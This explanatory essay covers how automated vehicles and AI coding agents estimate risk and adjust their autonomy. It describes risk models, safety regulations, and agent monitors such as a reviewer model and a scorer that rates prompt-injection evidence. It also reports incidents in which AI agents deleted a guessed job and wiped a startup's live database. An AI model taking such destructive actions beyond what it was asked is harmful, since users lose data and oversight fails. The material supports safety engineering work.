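# AI agents that estimate the risk of their situation and adjust their own autonomy

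## What does it mean for a machine to set its own autonomy by risk?

Some machines estimate how dangerous their current situation is and use the estimate to decide how much they may do on their own. Engineers of robots and automated vehicles worked on the idea first. Developers are now building something similar for AI agents, which are language models that act through software tools.

A self-driving car in heavy rain shows the simplest form of a machine setting its own autonomy by risk. Water reduces the grip of the tyres. The survey *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2021) gives a road friction coefficient of about 0.7 on a dry road and 0.4 in rain, at 80 km/h. By the textbook formula (speed squared, divided by twice the friction coefficient times gravity), the car needs about 63 metres to brake to a stop in rain, compared with 36 on a dry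 road. So it slows down and leaves a longer gap to the car ahead. Waymo's *Creating an all weather driver* (2025) describes much the same behaviour on winter roads, where its driving system adjusts speed, acceleration and braking by itself when it detects lower traction.

The other case is a coding agent, which edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. It rewrites source files without approval, but when its plan calls for deleting a database that other people also use, it waits for someone to approve the deletion. Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, draws roughly this line in its "auto mode". According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, edits inside the project folder run unchecked because version control lets the programmer review them later. A second model checks shell commands, and most other actions that could do real damage, before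 they run.

### The terms

Risk is how likely a harm is combined with how bad it would be, as defined in the safety standard ISO Guide 51. *Risk Management Core* (Salem, Kirschbaum and colleagues, 2023) builds on that definition for automated driving. Stakes are only how bad the result would be if the action turned out wrong, however likely that is. Rain raises the risk of a crash mainly by making one more likely, whereas the shared database raises the stakes because a mistake there would do more harm.

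Autonomy here means what a system may do without a person's approval at a given moment. It consists of permissions to take specific actions, such as writing a file or driving above a certain speed. Escalation means passing a decision to a person instead of acting. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) distinguishes escalation from a checkpoint, which is a pause at a predetermined step, however well the work is going. An agent escalates only when its own assessment of the situation counts against continuing, so escalation, unlike a checkpoint, depends on the quality of that assessment.

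An agent can act with high autonomy at low risk. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic had its model Claude score 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a software tool by an agent) for autonomy and risk, each on a scale from 1 to 10. Automated health checks on computer systems averaged 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk. Moving sodium metal and reactive chemicals around a laboratory averaged 2.9 for autonomy and 4.8 for risk.

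### Being wrong, doing harm and undoing it

People who call an action risky may mean that it is probably a mistake, or that a mistake would be expensive, or that nobody could stop or repair the damage. A crude formula keeps these apart:

expected harm = p × h × (1 − r)

The expected loss from an action can be written as p × h × (1 − r), where p is the chance that the action is wrong, h is the harm if nothing intervenes, and r is the share of that harm that the system or the people around it can still prevent or undo. The standards do not prescribe this formula, and it assumes that every harm can be measured on one scale, but it shows what a system misses if it tracks only its own error rate. Suppose an agent is wrong once in a hundred times, both when it edits a file and when it deletes a table, and either mistake would destroy ten hours of work. If version control recovers 99% of the lost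 edits and nothing recovers the table, the expected loss is 0.001 hours for the edit and 0.1 hours for the deletion, a hundredfold difference at the same error rate.

An action's risk can come almost entirely from the chance that the agent is wrong. In one example adapted from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to "cancel my job", meaning a task running on a shared group of computers. The agent looked through the list, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Cancelling a job is routine, and the same command would have been fine if the user had supplied the job's identifier. But the agent was guessing, and the job could have belonged to someone else.

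The severity of harm can also vary while the chance of error stays the same. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a review of flagged sessions in which a model graded the severity of harm from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a live database 7, and leaking a company's entire source code 10. A separate scale recorded how explicitly the user had asked for the action. The separation matters because a clear instruction makes it less likely that the agent has misread the user, but doesn't make deleting the rows less harmful.

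Risk depends partly on the ability to prevent or undo harm. *Risk Structures* (Gleirscher, 2019) gives the example of a car that loses its brakes. The car is in a riskier state even though the road and traffic have not changed, because it can no longer brake to avoid a collision. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* describes a software example from April 2026. An agent working for the startup PocketOS made an error in staging, the rehearsal copy of a service, that reached the live data. The hosting company's interface let a single call erase a storage volume without confirmation, and that volume held both the live data and its backups. With a backup stored elsewhere, the error would have been just as likely but only a nuisance. Safin and Balta point out that an action's reversibility does not depend on who authorises it, so human approval would not have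 made the deletion any easier to undo.

Car-safety engineers have long kept similar quantities apart. Salem and colleagues describe how, under the road-vehicle standard ISO 26262, manufacturers classify each hazardous event by severity, exposure and controllability, which is whether the driver or others involved could still bring the event under control. The match is loose, since exposure concerns how often a vehicle is in the relevant situation, not how often it errs. The larger difference is that manufacturers classify events during design, whereas dynamic risk assessment estimates risk during operation, from the situation at hand.

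### The loop

Most designs share a cycle that software researchers call MAPE-K, for monitor, analyse, plan and execute, with a shared store of knowledge. *State of the Art on Self-adaptive Systems* (Mahdavi Hezavehi, 2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which a "managed system" does the work and a "managing system" monitors and adjusts it, and also monitors its surroundings.

In the rain, the car first observes wheel slip, visibility, the distance to the next vehicle, and the state of its own brakes and cameras. It uses these observations to estimate the risk, by methods that range from simple physics to learned models. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the car restricts its permissions, for example to a lower top speed and a longer minimum gap, and then drives within them. When the road dries, it restores its earlier permissions.

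For a language-model agent the estimate may be a score. *ClawSentry* (2026) describes a security monitor that rates each proposed action on six dimensions: the danger of the tool (D₁), the sensitivity of the target (D₂), the danger of the command (D₃), recent high-risk decisions in the session (D₄), how little the agent and its workspace deserve trust (D₅), and evidence of prompt injection (D₆), meaning instructions that someone has hidden in material the agent reads in order to redirect it. It combines them as

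B = w₁₂₃ · max(D₁, D₂, D₃) + w₄D₄ + w₅D₅

S = B · (1 + λD₆/3)

where the w's and λ are weights. Taking the maximum of the first three means that one alarming feature is enough; an average would let a harmless-looking tool dilute a very sensitive target. Injection evidence multiplies the rest, so it amplifies danger that the other dimensions have already registered. And because of D₄, the same command scores higher after a string of dangerous ones.

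Restoring permissions is awkward and gets less attention than removing them. If the same threshold is used for both, an estimate that hovers around it will make the system switch back and forth between two modes, so a designer may want to restore permissions only when the risk falls well below the level that restricted them. Some risks don't pass at all. Gleirscher models a risk factor as inactive, active or mitigated, and notes that a car cannot repair failed brakes while it is driving, so a restriction imposed for that reason should outlast the trip. *ClawSentry* lets old session risk expire, but is stricter about new judgements. Its second stage, which includes a language model, may raise the first stage's rating but needs a separately validated clearance to lower it.

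Designers also choose which system estimates the risk. It can be the agent taking the action, which usually has the most context. Anthropic found that Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This suggests that it has some sense of its own uncertainty, though the company says it may not be stopping at the right moments. But when the agent estimates its own risk, one misunderstanding can spoil both the action and the estimate. An agent that mistakes a shared resource for a private test copy will try to delete it and will also rate the deletion as safe.

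A separate component avoids some of this. The reviewer in Claude Code, a model that judges the agent's proposed action before it runs, receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that the agent cannot use them to persuade the reviewer. This also removes useful context. If the user never named a particular job, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked it up or made it up. In this arrangement, the agent and reviewer set their autonomy as one system, rather than the agent setting it alone.

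A person can also judge the risk by reading the proposed action. Anthropic still recommends this for high-stakes changes to live infrastructure.

### Fixed limits and adaptive ones

An agent's autonomy can instead be fixed at design time. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define five levels by the user's role. An operator directs the work and calls on the agent for help; a collaborator shares the work; a consultant comments on the agent's plans; an approver signs off on consequential actions; an observer watches. They argue that the level is "a deliberate design decision", separate from the agent's capability, so a very capable agent may still have to consult its user before every step. Driving also has automation levels, as well as the operational design domain, which is the set of roads, weather and speeds in which a vehicle's makers intend it to work.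 If a car's domain excludes snow, that limit is fixed and applies even in light snow.

A system can combine the two approaches. In Safin and Balta's account, escalation lowers autonomy at a single step of a system that otherwise runs with little supervision. On that reading, a level sets a ceiling, and the system adjusts its autonomy below it. Fixed limits have the advantage that an auditor can read them in advance. For example, a checkpoint that always fires at step six is easier to verify than a pause that depends on a model's estimate.

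Fixed limits reduce performance. Weiss and Trapp (2019) argue in *Towards Dynamic Safety Management for Autonomous Systems* that established static methods require worst-case assumptions so strict that nobody could develop autonomous systems at reasonable cost. On ice, the survey's friction coefficient falls to 0.18. A car that must always be able to brake within 36 metres can do 80 km/h on a dry road, but only about 40 km/h if its makers have to assume ice all year round. A car that adapts its limit to the conditions can still do 80 km/h when the road is dry.

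*Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* (Schneider, Reich and colleagues, 2024) makes the same case with Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules that includes safe distances between cars. Engineers set its parameters during development, which can make driving overly cautious, since human drivers quite often keep shorter distances in ordinary traffic. Adjusting the parameters to the current risk would relax them where the situation allows. It would also let a vehicle with a minor fault keep driving where the fault poses little danger, instead of stopping as worst-case rules require.

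But the adaptive car is only as safe as its risk estimate. If it classifies ice as dry road and drives at 80 km/h, it needs about 140 metres to stop but has allowed only 36. The car with the fixed limit avoids this error because its limit doesn't depend on recognising ice. Schneider and colleagues call it an open research question whether engineers can find safeguards for AI-based risk models as effective as those for conventional software. They would therefore keep a simple, conventionally built last line of defence beneath the adaptive layers. Claude Code's "hard denies" serve a similar purpose. Anthropic designed the reviewer never to approve certain actions, such as sending a user's secrets to an outside destination, and someone who wants to take one of these actions has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand. Adaptation within fixed outer bounds seems the sensible compromise,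 although it leaves open how wide the bounds should be.

Mahdavi Hezavehi reviews how self-adaptive software, which reconfigures itself at runtime, chooses between its options, and concludes that estimated risk "is rarely considered". Most approaches weigh only an option's expected benefit, such as faster responses or lower energy use. Some also consider how much time, bandwidth or battery power the change would use. The review describes only one runtime approach that refers to risk, a 2017 method by Cailliau and van Lamsweerde that was tested on ambulance dispatching. It monitors how often obstacles to the system's goals occur, works out how serious the consequences are, and switches countermeasures accordingly.

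The finding deserves some caution because the essay lays the ground for its author's own doctoral research on risk-aware adaptation and samples representative work without counting papers. It also classes as benefit-only a 2023 system that judges whether a small drone is stable and then steadies it, has it loiter or lands it on the spot, though many engineers would call that a response to risk. In automated driving, by contrast, Gleirscher's review of risk-aware control goes back to a 2007 method for calculating a car's risk of colliding with an oncoming vehicle.

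## How does an automated vehicle estimate the risk of its current situation?

The simplest estimate of driving risk is the time to collision, which is the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the closing speed. A car 40 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second has a time to collision of four seconds. But if both cars are travelling at 50 km/h, the closing speed is zero and the time to collision is infinite, even if the driver in front is about to brake for a pedestrian. The measure also leaves out the condition of the car's own brakes.

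Schneider and colleagues describe an architecture called dynamic risk management that deals with these two problems separately. Dynamic risk assessment estimates how dangerous the outside situation is, and dynamic capability assessment tracks what the vehicle can currently do to stay safe. Dynamic risk control combines the two results and plans a response, such as a longer following distance. All three run alongside the ordinary driving software and adjust its safety settings.

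### Why the vehicle has to assess itself as well

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h and a pedestrian is standing at the kerb 15 metres ahead. Leaving aside reaction time, the car needs about 12 metres to stop if it can brake at 8 m/s², but about 19 metres if worn brakes limit it to 5 m/s². Assessing the surroundings can establish how likely the pedestrian is to step into the road, but whether the car would then hit the pedestrian depends on the brakes.

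Capability assessment isn't enough by itself either, because the worn brakes matter a great deal here and very little on an empty road. In Schneider and colleagues' scheme, risk assessment treats the vehicle as a black box and works out what would happen in the present situation if it misbehaved in a particular way, for example by failing to brake. Capability assessment adds an estimate of how well the vehicle can still prevent the accident or make it less severe.

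Some conditions affect both assessments. Fog, for example, makes a camera's output less certain, which engineers could treat as a weaker sensor or as a more dangerous road. If they did both without noticing, the car would count the fog twice and slow down more than it needs to. Schneider and colleagues therefore advise dividing the work between the two assessments carefully. They also point out that single readings from a learned perception system are often so uncertain that a car responding to every one would restrict itself too often. One remedy is to combine the uncertainties of successive readings.

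When a car shares the driving with a person, the risk also depends on that person's condition. *DEV* (2025), a framework for such cars, compares the demands of the driving task with the combined resources of driver and vehicle. Risk rises when those resources fall short of the demands, as they might with a tired driver in a car whose lane-keeping has failed. Assessing risk from the interplay of driver, environment and vehicle "remains a major challenge", according to *DEV*.

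### Conditional safety certificates

Capability assessment can be fairly conventional engineering. Schneider and colleagues have worked for more than ten years on conditional safety certificates, or ConSerts. An ordinary certificate covers a machine under one set of assumptions. A ConSert contains several possible guarantees, each tied to certain conditions. Safety experts or an authorised body examine the argument for every guarantee in advance, so at run time the machine only has to check which conditions hold.

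Their example is a round baler, a farm machine that picks up cut hay or straw and rolls it into bales while a tractor pulls it. Under a scheme called tractor implement management, the baler can take control of the tractor's speed and steering. The baler's manufacturer knows the interface between the machines, because the industry has agreed on it, but doesn't know which tractor a farmer will attach or how reliable that tractor's speed control is. The manufacturer also can't assume that the combination is safe just because each machine is safe on its own.

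By convention, the maker of the baling application is responsible for the whole combination. Its engineers start with hazards such as the tractor accelerating or steering when it shouldn't. They deal with causes of these hazards inside the baler by the usual methods. They write causes in the tractor, or in another company's sensor, as conditions in the baler's ConSert.

For example, with invented figures, the ConSert might permit baling at 15 km/h if the tractor guarantees to stop any unwanted acceleration within half a second, but only at 8 km/h if the tractor guarantees to stop it within one second. When the farmer connects the machines, the tractor and the sensors determine their own guarantees and send them to the baler. The baler then determines the strongest guarantee it can give for the combination and sets the maximum speed. If a sensor fails during baling, the baler can repeat the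 calculation and lower the maximum speed.

The run-time part needs little more than the logical operators "and", "or" and "not", so Schneider and colleagues expect engineers to be able to build it to the standard of other safety-critical software. They don't have the same expectation for AI-based risk models. However, a ConSert covers only variants that somebody foresaw. It also can't express that a sensor is probably working, since a condition either holds or doesn't. Schneider and colleagues suggest adding probabilities, which would make the certificates more flexible but presumably harder to check.

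### Anticipating other road users

Assessing the outside situation is harder because it involves prediction. According to Schneider and colleagues, every method has to choose which features of the situation to observe, project them into the future and rate the danger of the result. Time to collision, for example, uses distance and speed, and projects them by assuming that nobody changes speed.

SINADRA (situation-aware dynamic risk assessment) uses more of what a human driver would notice. Reich and Trapp (2020) proposed it in *SINADRA* to imitate human reasoning about risk under uncertainty. The features it uses can include the road layout, the weather, the lighting, the traffic rules and how other road users interact. It represents their effects in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node is an uncertain quantity and each arrow runs from one quantity to another that depends directly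 on it, without ever forming a loop. Each node has a table that gives the probabilities of its values for every combination of values of the nodes that point to it. When the vehicle observes some of the quantities, it can update the probabilities of the rest.

A tiny network is enough to show the difference from time to collision. Say that a car ahead brakes in the next few seconds with probability 0.6 if a pedestrian is waiting at a crossing, and 0.05 otherwise. The camera reports a pedestrian, but because of rain the report is only 70% likely to be right. The probability of braking is then

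0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.435

With these made-up numbers, the estimate rises from 5% to more than 40% before the car ahead starts to slow down. Methods that track only the motion of other vehicles have nothing to react to at that point.

*Towards a Software Component to Perform Situation-Aware Dynamic Risk Assessment* (Reich, Wellstein and colleagues, 2021) implements the proposal as open-source software. The program first identifies the class of situation, then uses a Bayesian network to predict what another road user intends to do. From this prediction, it generates paths the other vehicle might take, with their probabilities, and rates the risk across them. Reich and colleagues demonstrated the program in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, by estimating the risk that a vehicle in front would brake.

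An engineer can inspect every arrow and probability in such a network, which is a considerable advantage for safety work. But someone has to decide which features matter and find the probabilities, and a network built for motorways may not suit a town. Schneider and colleagues consider it unsolved which risk factors to use and which criterion should combine them to separate safe situations from unsafe ones.

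### From threat to collision

*ReSonAte* (Runtime Safety Evaluation in Autonomous Systems; Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2021) estimates the expected rate of collisions in the current conditions, which is easier to interpret. It starts from a bow-tie diagram, a standard way to draw how an accident develops. The left side shows threats, common events that could lead to trouble. Lines from the threats meet in the middle at the "top event", where control of the hazard is lost, and then spread out on the right towards the consequences. Barriers on the left-hand lines can prevent the top event, and barriers on the right can stop it from leading to the consequences.

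In the simulated car, the threats are a pedestrian crossing the road and another vehicle in the car's path. The top event is that the car approaches either one at an unsafe speed, and the consequence is a collision. The barrier on the left is the main driving controller, a neural network that uses camera images and should slow the car in time. The barrier on the right is automatic emergency braking, which uses radar and overrides the main controller.

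Bow-tie diagrams are normally fixed drawings. Hartsell and colleagues make the threat rates and the barriers' chances of success depend on the current state, s. The state consists of any component failures, the environment, and the outputs of monitors that watch the system. For one threat and two barriers, the formula is

R(collision | s) = R(threat | s) × [1 − P(b₁ | s)] × [1 − P(b₂ | s)]

R is a rate per minute, and P(b | s) is the probability that barrier b works in state s, so each bracket is the probability that a barrier fails. If there are several threats, the car calculates the rate at which each gets past its barriers, adds these rates to get the rate of the top event, and multiplies the total by the failure probability of the barriers on the right.

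Illustrative numbers for rain show how quickly the estimate can change:

| | Clear weather | Heavy rain |
|---|---|---|
| Obstructions per minute | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Main controller fails | 5% | 20% |
| Emergency braking fails | 2% | 10% |
| Collisions per minute | 0.0001 | 0.002 |

In clear weather, this car would average one collision per 10,000 minutes, or about a week of continuous driving. In heavy rain, it would average one per 500 minutes, or a little over eight hours. Obstructions are no more common in the rain, but one barrier is four times as likely to fail and the other five times, which together make the collision rate twenty times as high. Hartsell and colleagues calculate the probability of at least one collision in time t as 1 − e^(−λt), where λ is the collision rate. For an hour's drive, this gives 0.6% in clear weather and 11% in heavy rain.

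Each consequence also has a severity class, and each class has a maximum acceptable rate. If the estimated rate exceeds that maximum, the car can take a precaution such as stopping. Engineers assign the severity class in advance, so ReSonAte updates only the likelihood of a consequence as the car drives, not its severity. A collision at 20 km/h therefore counts the same as one at 100 km/h. Hartsell and colleagues plan to add a severity estimate that changes too.

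The multiplication assumes that, in any given state, the barriers fail independently. Rain can weaken both barriers without violating this assumption if the state includes rain, because both failure probabilities then reflect it. If something outside the state, such as a failing power supply, makes the barriers fail together, the true collision rate is higher than the product.

The risk estimate can be too low when the car can't determine whether it is raining. If clear weather and heavy rain are equally likely, the expected rate is halfway between 0.0001 and 0.002, or 0.00105. The general formula in *ReSonAte* instead averages the two sides of the bow-tie separately before multiplying them. The main controller's average failure rate is 12.5% and that of emergency braking is 6%, which gives 0.1 × 0.125 × 0.06 = 0.00075, almost 30% too low. Averaging separately ignores that both barriers are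 weak at the same time. The error disappears when the weather is known with certainty, as Hartsell and colleagues assume in their experiments.

### Where the probabilities come from, and how well they work

To measure how often a barrier fails, Hartsell and colleagues simulated scenes that contained only one threat and counted how often the top event followed. If it followed in k of n scenes, they estimated the failure probability as (k + 1)/(n + 2). The added 1 and 2 prevent false certainty when the sample is small. For example, eight scenes without a failure give an estimate of 10% instead of zero.

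Hartsell and colleagues used 300 scenes for the main controller's response to other vehicles. Its success depends on seven monitor outputs. Six indicate whether each of the three cameras is blurred or blocked, and the seventh shows how far the current images differ from those the monitor was trained on. Testing every combination would take many scenes, so they measured the effect of each output separately and combined the results by assuming that the outputs are independent. This assumption is separate from the one about barriers, and it is not obviously safe, since whatever blocks one camera may well block its neighbour.

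Hartsell and colleagues evaluated ReSonAte by running the car in CARLA through 46 scenes with different amounts of cloud, rain and standing water, and added camera faults and excessive brightness. They compared the average collision rate that ReSonAte estimated for each run with the number of collisions that occurred, which gave 608 data points. They report a strong correlation but give no coefficient. Estimates above one collision a minute tended to be too high.

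They also compared ReSonAte with a constant estimate of 0.829 collisions a minute, the average over all the runs. The test was how probable each method made the collisions that actually happened. On a logarithmic scale, where higher is better, ReSonAte scored −709.8 and the constant −740.7. That is overwhelming evidence in favour of the changing estimate over the whole set, especially as the constant had the benefit of hindsight. Per run the advantage is modest: a difference of 30.9 spread over 608 runs means that ReSonAte made the outcome of an average run about 5% more probable. Some of this is unavoidable, because even a perfect collision rate leaves a lot to chance in a single minute.

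The risk calculation takes only 0.3 milliseconds, but it needs the monitors, and adding them lengthened the car's processing cycle from 24 to 217 milliseconds on a powerful desktop computer. At 50 km/h, a car travels 2.7 metres in the extra 193 milliseconds. Hartsell and colleagues give tens of milliseconds as a typical deadline for such systems, so the 0.3-millisecond figure makes the method look more ready for a vehicle than it is.

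A bigger limitation is that the simulated car crashed almost once a minute, which makes collisions easy to count but is far too often for a car on real roads. At the illustrative clear-weather rate of 0.0001 collisions a minute, an engineer would need about a million minutes (nearly two years) of simulated driving to observe 100 collisions and estimate the rate to within roughly 10%. Unusual combinations of faults and weather would take even longer. Hartsell and colleagues acknowledge that random sampling would rarely produce accidents in a more refined system, and propose steering the simulations towards dangerous conditions.

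The same simulator supplied both the barrier probabilities and the test. The simulation specifies how radar noise increases with rain, and the researchers blur camera images by applying a filter. Good agreement shows that the method can recover the risks in the simulation. If real spray affects radar differently, the estimated collision rate will be wrong even though the formula is right.

Hartsell and colleagues also tried the method on a simulated underwater vehicle. When the efficiency of one thruster fell to 60%, the estimated likelihood of a collision rose to 0.25. It fell to 0.15 after the vehicle redistributed the work among its thrusters. Both changes are in a sensible direction, but the researchers had not yet checked the values against a large set of runs.

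### Learning the risk from data

Engineers might avoid some of this modelling by training a system on examples. Feth, Akram and colleagues (2018), in *Dynamic Risk Assessment for Vehicles of Higher Automation Levels by Deep Learning*, trained a neural network to assess the risk of a driving situation from front stereo camera images. Patel and Liggesmeyer (2024), in *LADRI*, object that such models mostly reflect distance and speed and neglect other aspects of how vehicles move. Their learning-based dynamic risk indicator (LADRI) uses radar, lidar, wheel-speed, pedal-position and other onboard data. They contrast it with SINADRA, which uses Bayesian networks, and concede that neural networks produce predictions without explanations.

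*Learning-based Dynamic Risk Indicators (LADRI) for Risk Prediction in Automated Driving Systems* (Patel, 2024) reports the full evaluation, which used simulated motorway driving. The models predict two of the ratings that car manufacturers normally assign during design, severity and controllability, each on a four-step scale. A third rating, exposure, stays fixed at its highest level. Two methods that combine many decision trees reached about 99.9% accuracy on both predicted ratings. The neural network, the technique used in the shorter LADRI paper, was the least accurate, with 91% for severity and 87% for controllability.

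The 99.9% is much less impressive than it sounds, because Patel took the correct answers from a fixed table rather than from accidents or expert judgements of each situation. The table uses three quantities: the time to collision, a minimum distance for avoiding a crash, and the deceleration needed to avoid one. The models receive all three as inputs, so they have learned to reproduce a table that a car could look up. An analysis of which inputs influenced the best model confirms this. Its severity ratings depended mainly on the time to collision and the minimum distance, and its controllability ratings on the minimum distance and the deceleration, as in the table.

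The table is also flawed because it assigns the highest severity to any time to collision below five seconds. A car four metres behind another and closing at one metre per second would get the same rating as one about to crash at motorway speed, although the slower collision would probably cause only minor damage. The table also treats larger minimum distances as safer, as though they measured the distance available. Patel defines minimum distance as the distance a car needs to avoid a collision, which by the formula grows with the car's speed. On that feature alone, a faster car would therefore receive a milder rating. Because of these flaws, a model can match the labels almost perfectly and still estimate danger poorly.

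Patel also tested a trained model in situations that were not in its training, including unintended acceleration, emergency braking on a wet road and another vehicle cutting in. Its ratings mostly followed the table, but during emergency braking at 27 metres per second it was late to give controllability the worst rating. A car would most need the warning at that moment, yet a short delay barely affects an accuracy figure averaged over a whole drive.

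A model trained on enough collisions or injuries could still find patterns that no engineer had put in a table. Patel warns that performance may suffer in rare situations, where data are scarce, and many dangerous situations are rare. For now, ReSonAte has the better evidence because its estimates were at least tested against simulated crashes.

### Using the operational design domain as evidence

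The operational design domain usually works as a fixed boundary. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) also uses the conditions that define the domain as evidence of how far to trust the car's perception. Its example is automated valet parking, where a driver leaves the car at a drop-off area and it drives itself to a space. The safety requirement is that the car must not hit a pedestrian while moving, and the perception component is the neural network that detects obstacles.

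One method starts with a hazard, such as failing to detect a pedestrian, and traces its possible causes in a fault tree, a diagram that uses "and" and "or" to show which combinations of events could lead to an accident. It then links these causes to measurable conditions, including rain, fog, lighting, the angle of the sun and the car's speed, and divides each condition into ranges. For example, rain counts as heavy from 0.77 centimetres an hour, and the worst of five fog levels begins when visibility drops below 60 metres.

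Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance then convert the fault tree into a Bayesian network. It includes the current conditions, how well the training data covered the relevant scenarios, how adequately engineers tested the detector, and the detector's own uncertainty. They measure this uncertainty by running the detector's neural network repeatedly with random parts switched off and seeing how much its outputs vary. As the car drives, it enters the observed weather, lighting and speed into the Bayesian network, which returns a confidence that the detector is working properly and a measure of how uncertain that confidence is.

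The detector's own uncertainty can be low even when its answers are wrong. For example, a neural network trained on little fog can give consistent but wrong answers in thick fog. The Bayesian network can still lower the confidence in those answers because the car has measured the visibility independently.

The result is a confidence in one component. To obtain a risk, the car would still need to combine this confidence with the chance that a pedestrian is there and the harm that a collision would do. ReSonAte could use the confidence as the success probability of a barrier. It currently estimates these probabilities from simulated failures, whereas Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance initially take theirs from experts and later refine them with data.

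A decision tree can also refine the limits of the domain by learning from simulation which combinations of conditions keep the car safe. The paper's example rules still need an engineer's attention, because at 60 km/h in moderate rain, with the same light, fog and sun angle, one rule puts the car outside its domain and another puts it inside. The demonstration changed the weather in CARLA while the car drove and displayed the resulting confidence. The paper gives no accuracy figures, so we don't know whether a confidence of 80%, for example, means that the detector works 80% of the time.

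### Evidence from real vehicles

Few published results from 2025 and 2026 test these estimates on real vehicles, but some recent work uses recordings of real traffic. *Fusing Driver Perceived and Physical Risk for Safety Critical Scenario Screening* (2026) applies a risk model to vehicles filmed at a junction without traffic lights. One car's estimated risk peaks after 1.5 seconds, when its path conflicts most closely with vehicles going straight on, and drops as the junction clears. The timing looks right, but a few selected cases are too few to measure how often the model would miss a danger or raise a false alarm. Because the traffic is recorded, the test also can't show how a car would change the situation by braking in response to its own estimate.

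*A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) allows for that feedback, but in a simulated copy of the road. It combines time to collision, minimum distance, lane departure, jerky motion and collisions into a single score, which it uses to choose scenarios for further testing. Engineers would still have to calibrate the score against traffic rules, vehicle limits and accident statistics before using it in practice.

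BMW has obtained approval for a system that drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks away from the road. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system's developers estimated its risk before release, using designed experiments, field data, expert knowledge and many simulated situations. The estimate covers the system as a whole across the conditions it is likely to meet. It supports the decision to sell the car, but doesn't show whether the car can recognise when its current situation is dangerous.

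Werling and colleagues also explain why road testing alone produces evidence so slowly. In a simplified example, a car brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of its three sensors detect one. In 1,000 encounters, one sensor never misses the pedestrian, another misses once and the third misses twice. If their failures are independent, the chance that the car fails to brake is about 1.1 in 100,000. Testers who could see only whether the car stopped would need around 100,000 successful stops, with no failures, to reach the same estimate.

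The hundredfold saving comes from the same multiplication that ReSonAte uses, and depends on the same assumption of independence. Validating a run-time estimate on the road would be even more demanding, because testers would need to know whether collisions are twenty times as frequent in the conditions where the car estimates twenty times the risk, as well as whether the overall collision rate is low. This requires enough driving, and enough accidents or near misses, in each set of conditions.

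## What can a vehicle do when its estimated risk rises?

When its risk estimate rises, an automated vehicle can drive more cautiously, give up some of its functions, ask a person for help or stop. It can begin to slow down almost at once, but handing over to a driver or finding a safe place to stop takes longer. It has to start these slower responses while the risk is still moderate, because two seconds before a collision it can only brake or steer.

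### From slowing down to pulling over

The mildest response is to slow down and increase the following distance. This requires little more than estimates of the grip, the visibility and the distance to the vehicle ahead. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) makes such adjustments compulsory for automated lane keeping systems, which drive on roads that separate opposing traffic and exclude pedestrians and cyclists. The manufacturer declares a maximum speed for ideal conditions, and the system must then set its own maximum for the current weather and state of its sensors. Up to 60 km/h, the regulation also sets minimum gaps, which for cars rise from 1 second at 7 km/h to 1.6 seconds (27 metres) at 60 km/h. If another vehicle cuts in, the system must reopen the gap without harsh braking, except in an emergency, because each driver behind might brake a little harder than the one in front.

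To switch off a function, the car has to identify which component has failed and which functions depend on it. Under Regulation No. 157, a system may change lanes only if no failure limits its ability to do so safely. A car with a faulty rear sensor might therefore keep driving in its lane at its usual speed but stop overtaking. If the fault appears halfway through a lane change, the car has to either finish the change or, if traffic allows, steer back.

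The robotaxi company Cruise used a graded scheme of this kind, with five "degraded states" listed in an accident investigation it filed with a California regulator (Cruise, 2024). In the mildest state, a car with a harmless fault keeps working until the end of its shift. In the next, it finishes its trip, under stricter driving limits if necessary, and returns to the depot. A car with a more serious fault pulls over. A car that has lost part of its main driving system slows gradually and avoids places such as intersections. If it has lost the whole system, it stops quickly in its lane. Pulling over needs more working equipment than stopping in the lane, so a car with the worst failures can't do it.

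A car with a driver can ask that person to take over. Regulation No. 157 calls this a transition demand and gives roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings and a load falling from a truck as possible reasons. The driver needs time to understand the situation. Research cited in the Cruise investigation found that attentive drivers take 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to respond to a hazard they expect, and that drivers take about 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected one at night. In three seconds, a car travels 50 metres at 60 km/h and 108 metres at 130 km/h, the highest speed the regulation allows. A driver who has been watching a film will probably need longer. The system has to switch off the film when it makes the demand, and control the wipers, demister and lights so that the driver can see out.

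A car without a driver can ask a remote assistant instead. This works only if the car has a working data connection, its cameras show the assistant what is wrong, and it can wait safely for the answer. A remote assistant may be able to help a car stuck behind a parked van, but is unlikely to prevent a collision two seconds away.

If nobody takes over, or a severe fault leaves no time to ask, the car carries out a minimal-risk manoeuvre. It can stop on the hard shoulder, in an emergency bay, in the slowest lane or in its own lane. To pull over, it needs working steering and brakes, a view of the traffic behind and an accurate estimate of where the edge of the road is. Regulation No. 157 normally requires it to wait three seconds after the manoeuvre begins before starting to change lanes. It should then avoid making an approaching vehicle brake harder than 3.7 m/s², compared with 3.0 m/s² in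 an ordinary lane change. Presumably the regulators accepted harder braking because a car stopped in a traffic lane is also dangerous.

### A formula for safe distance

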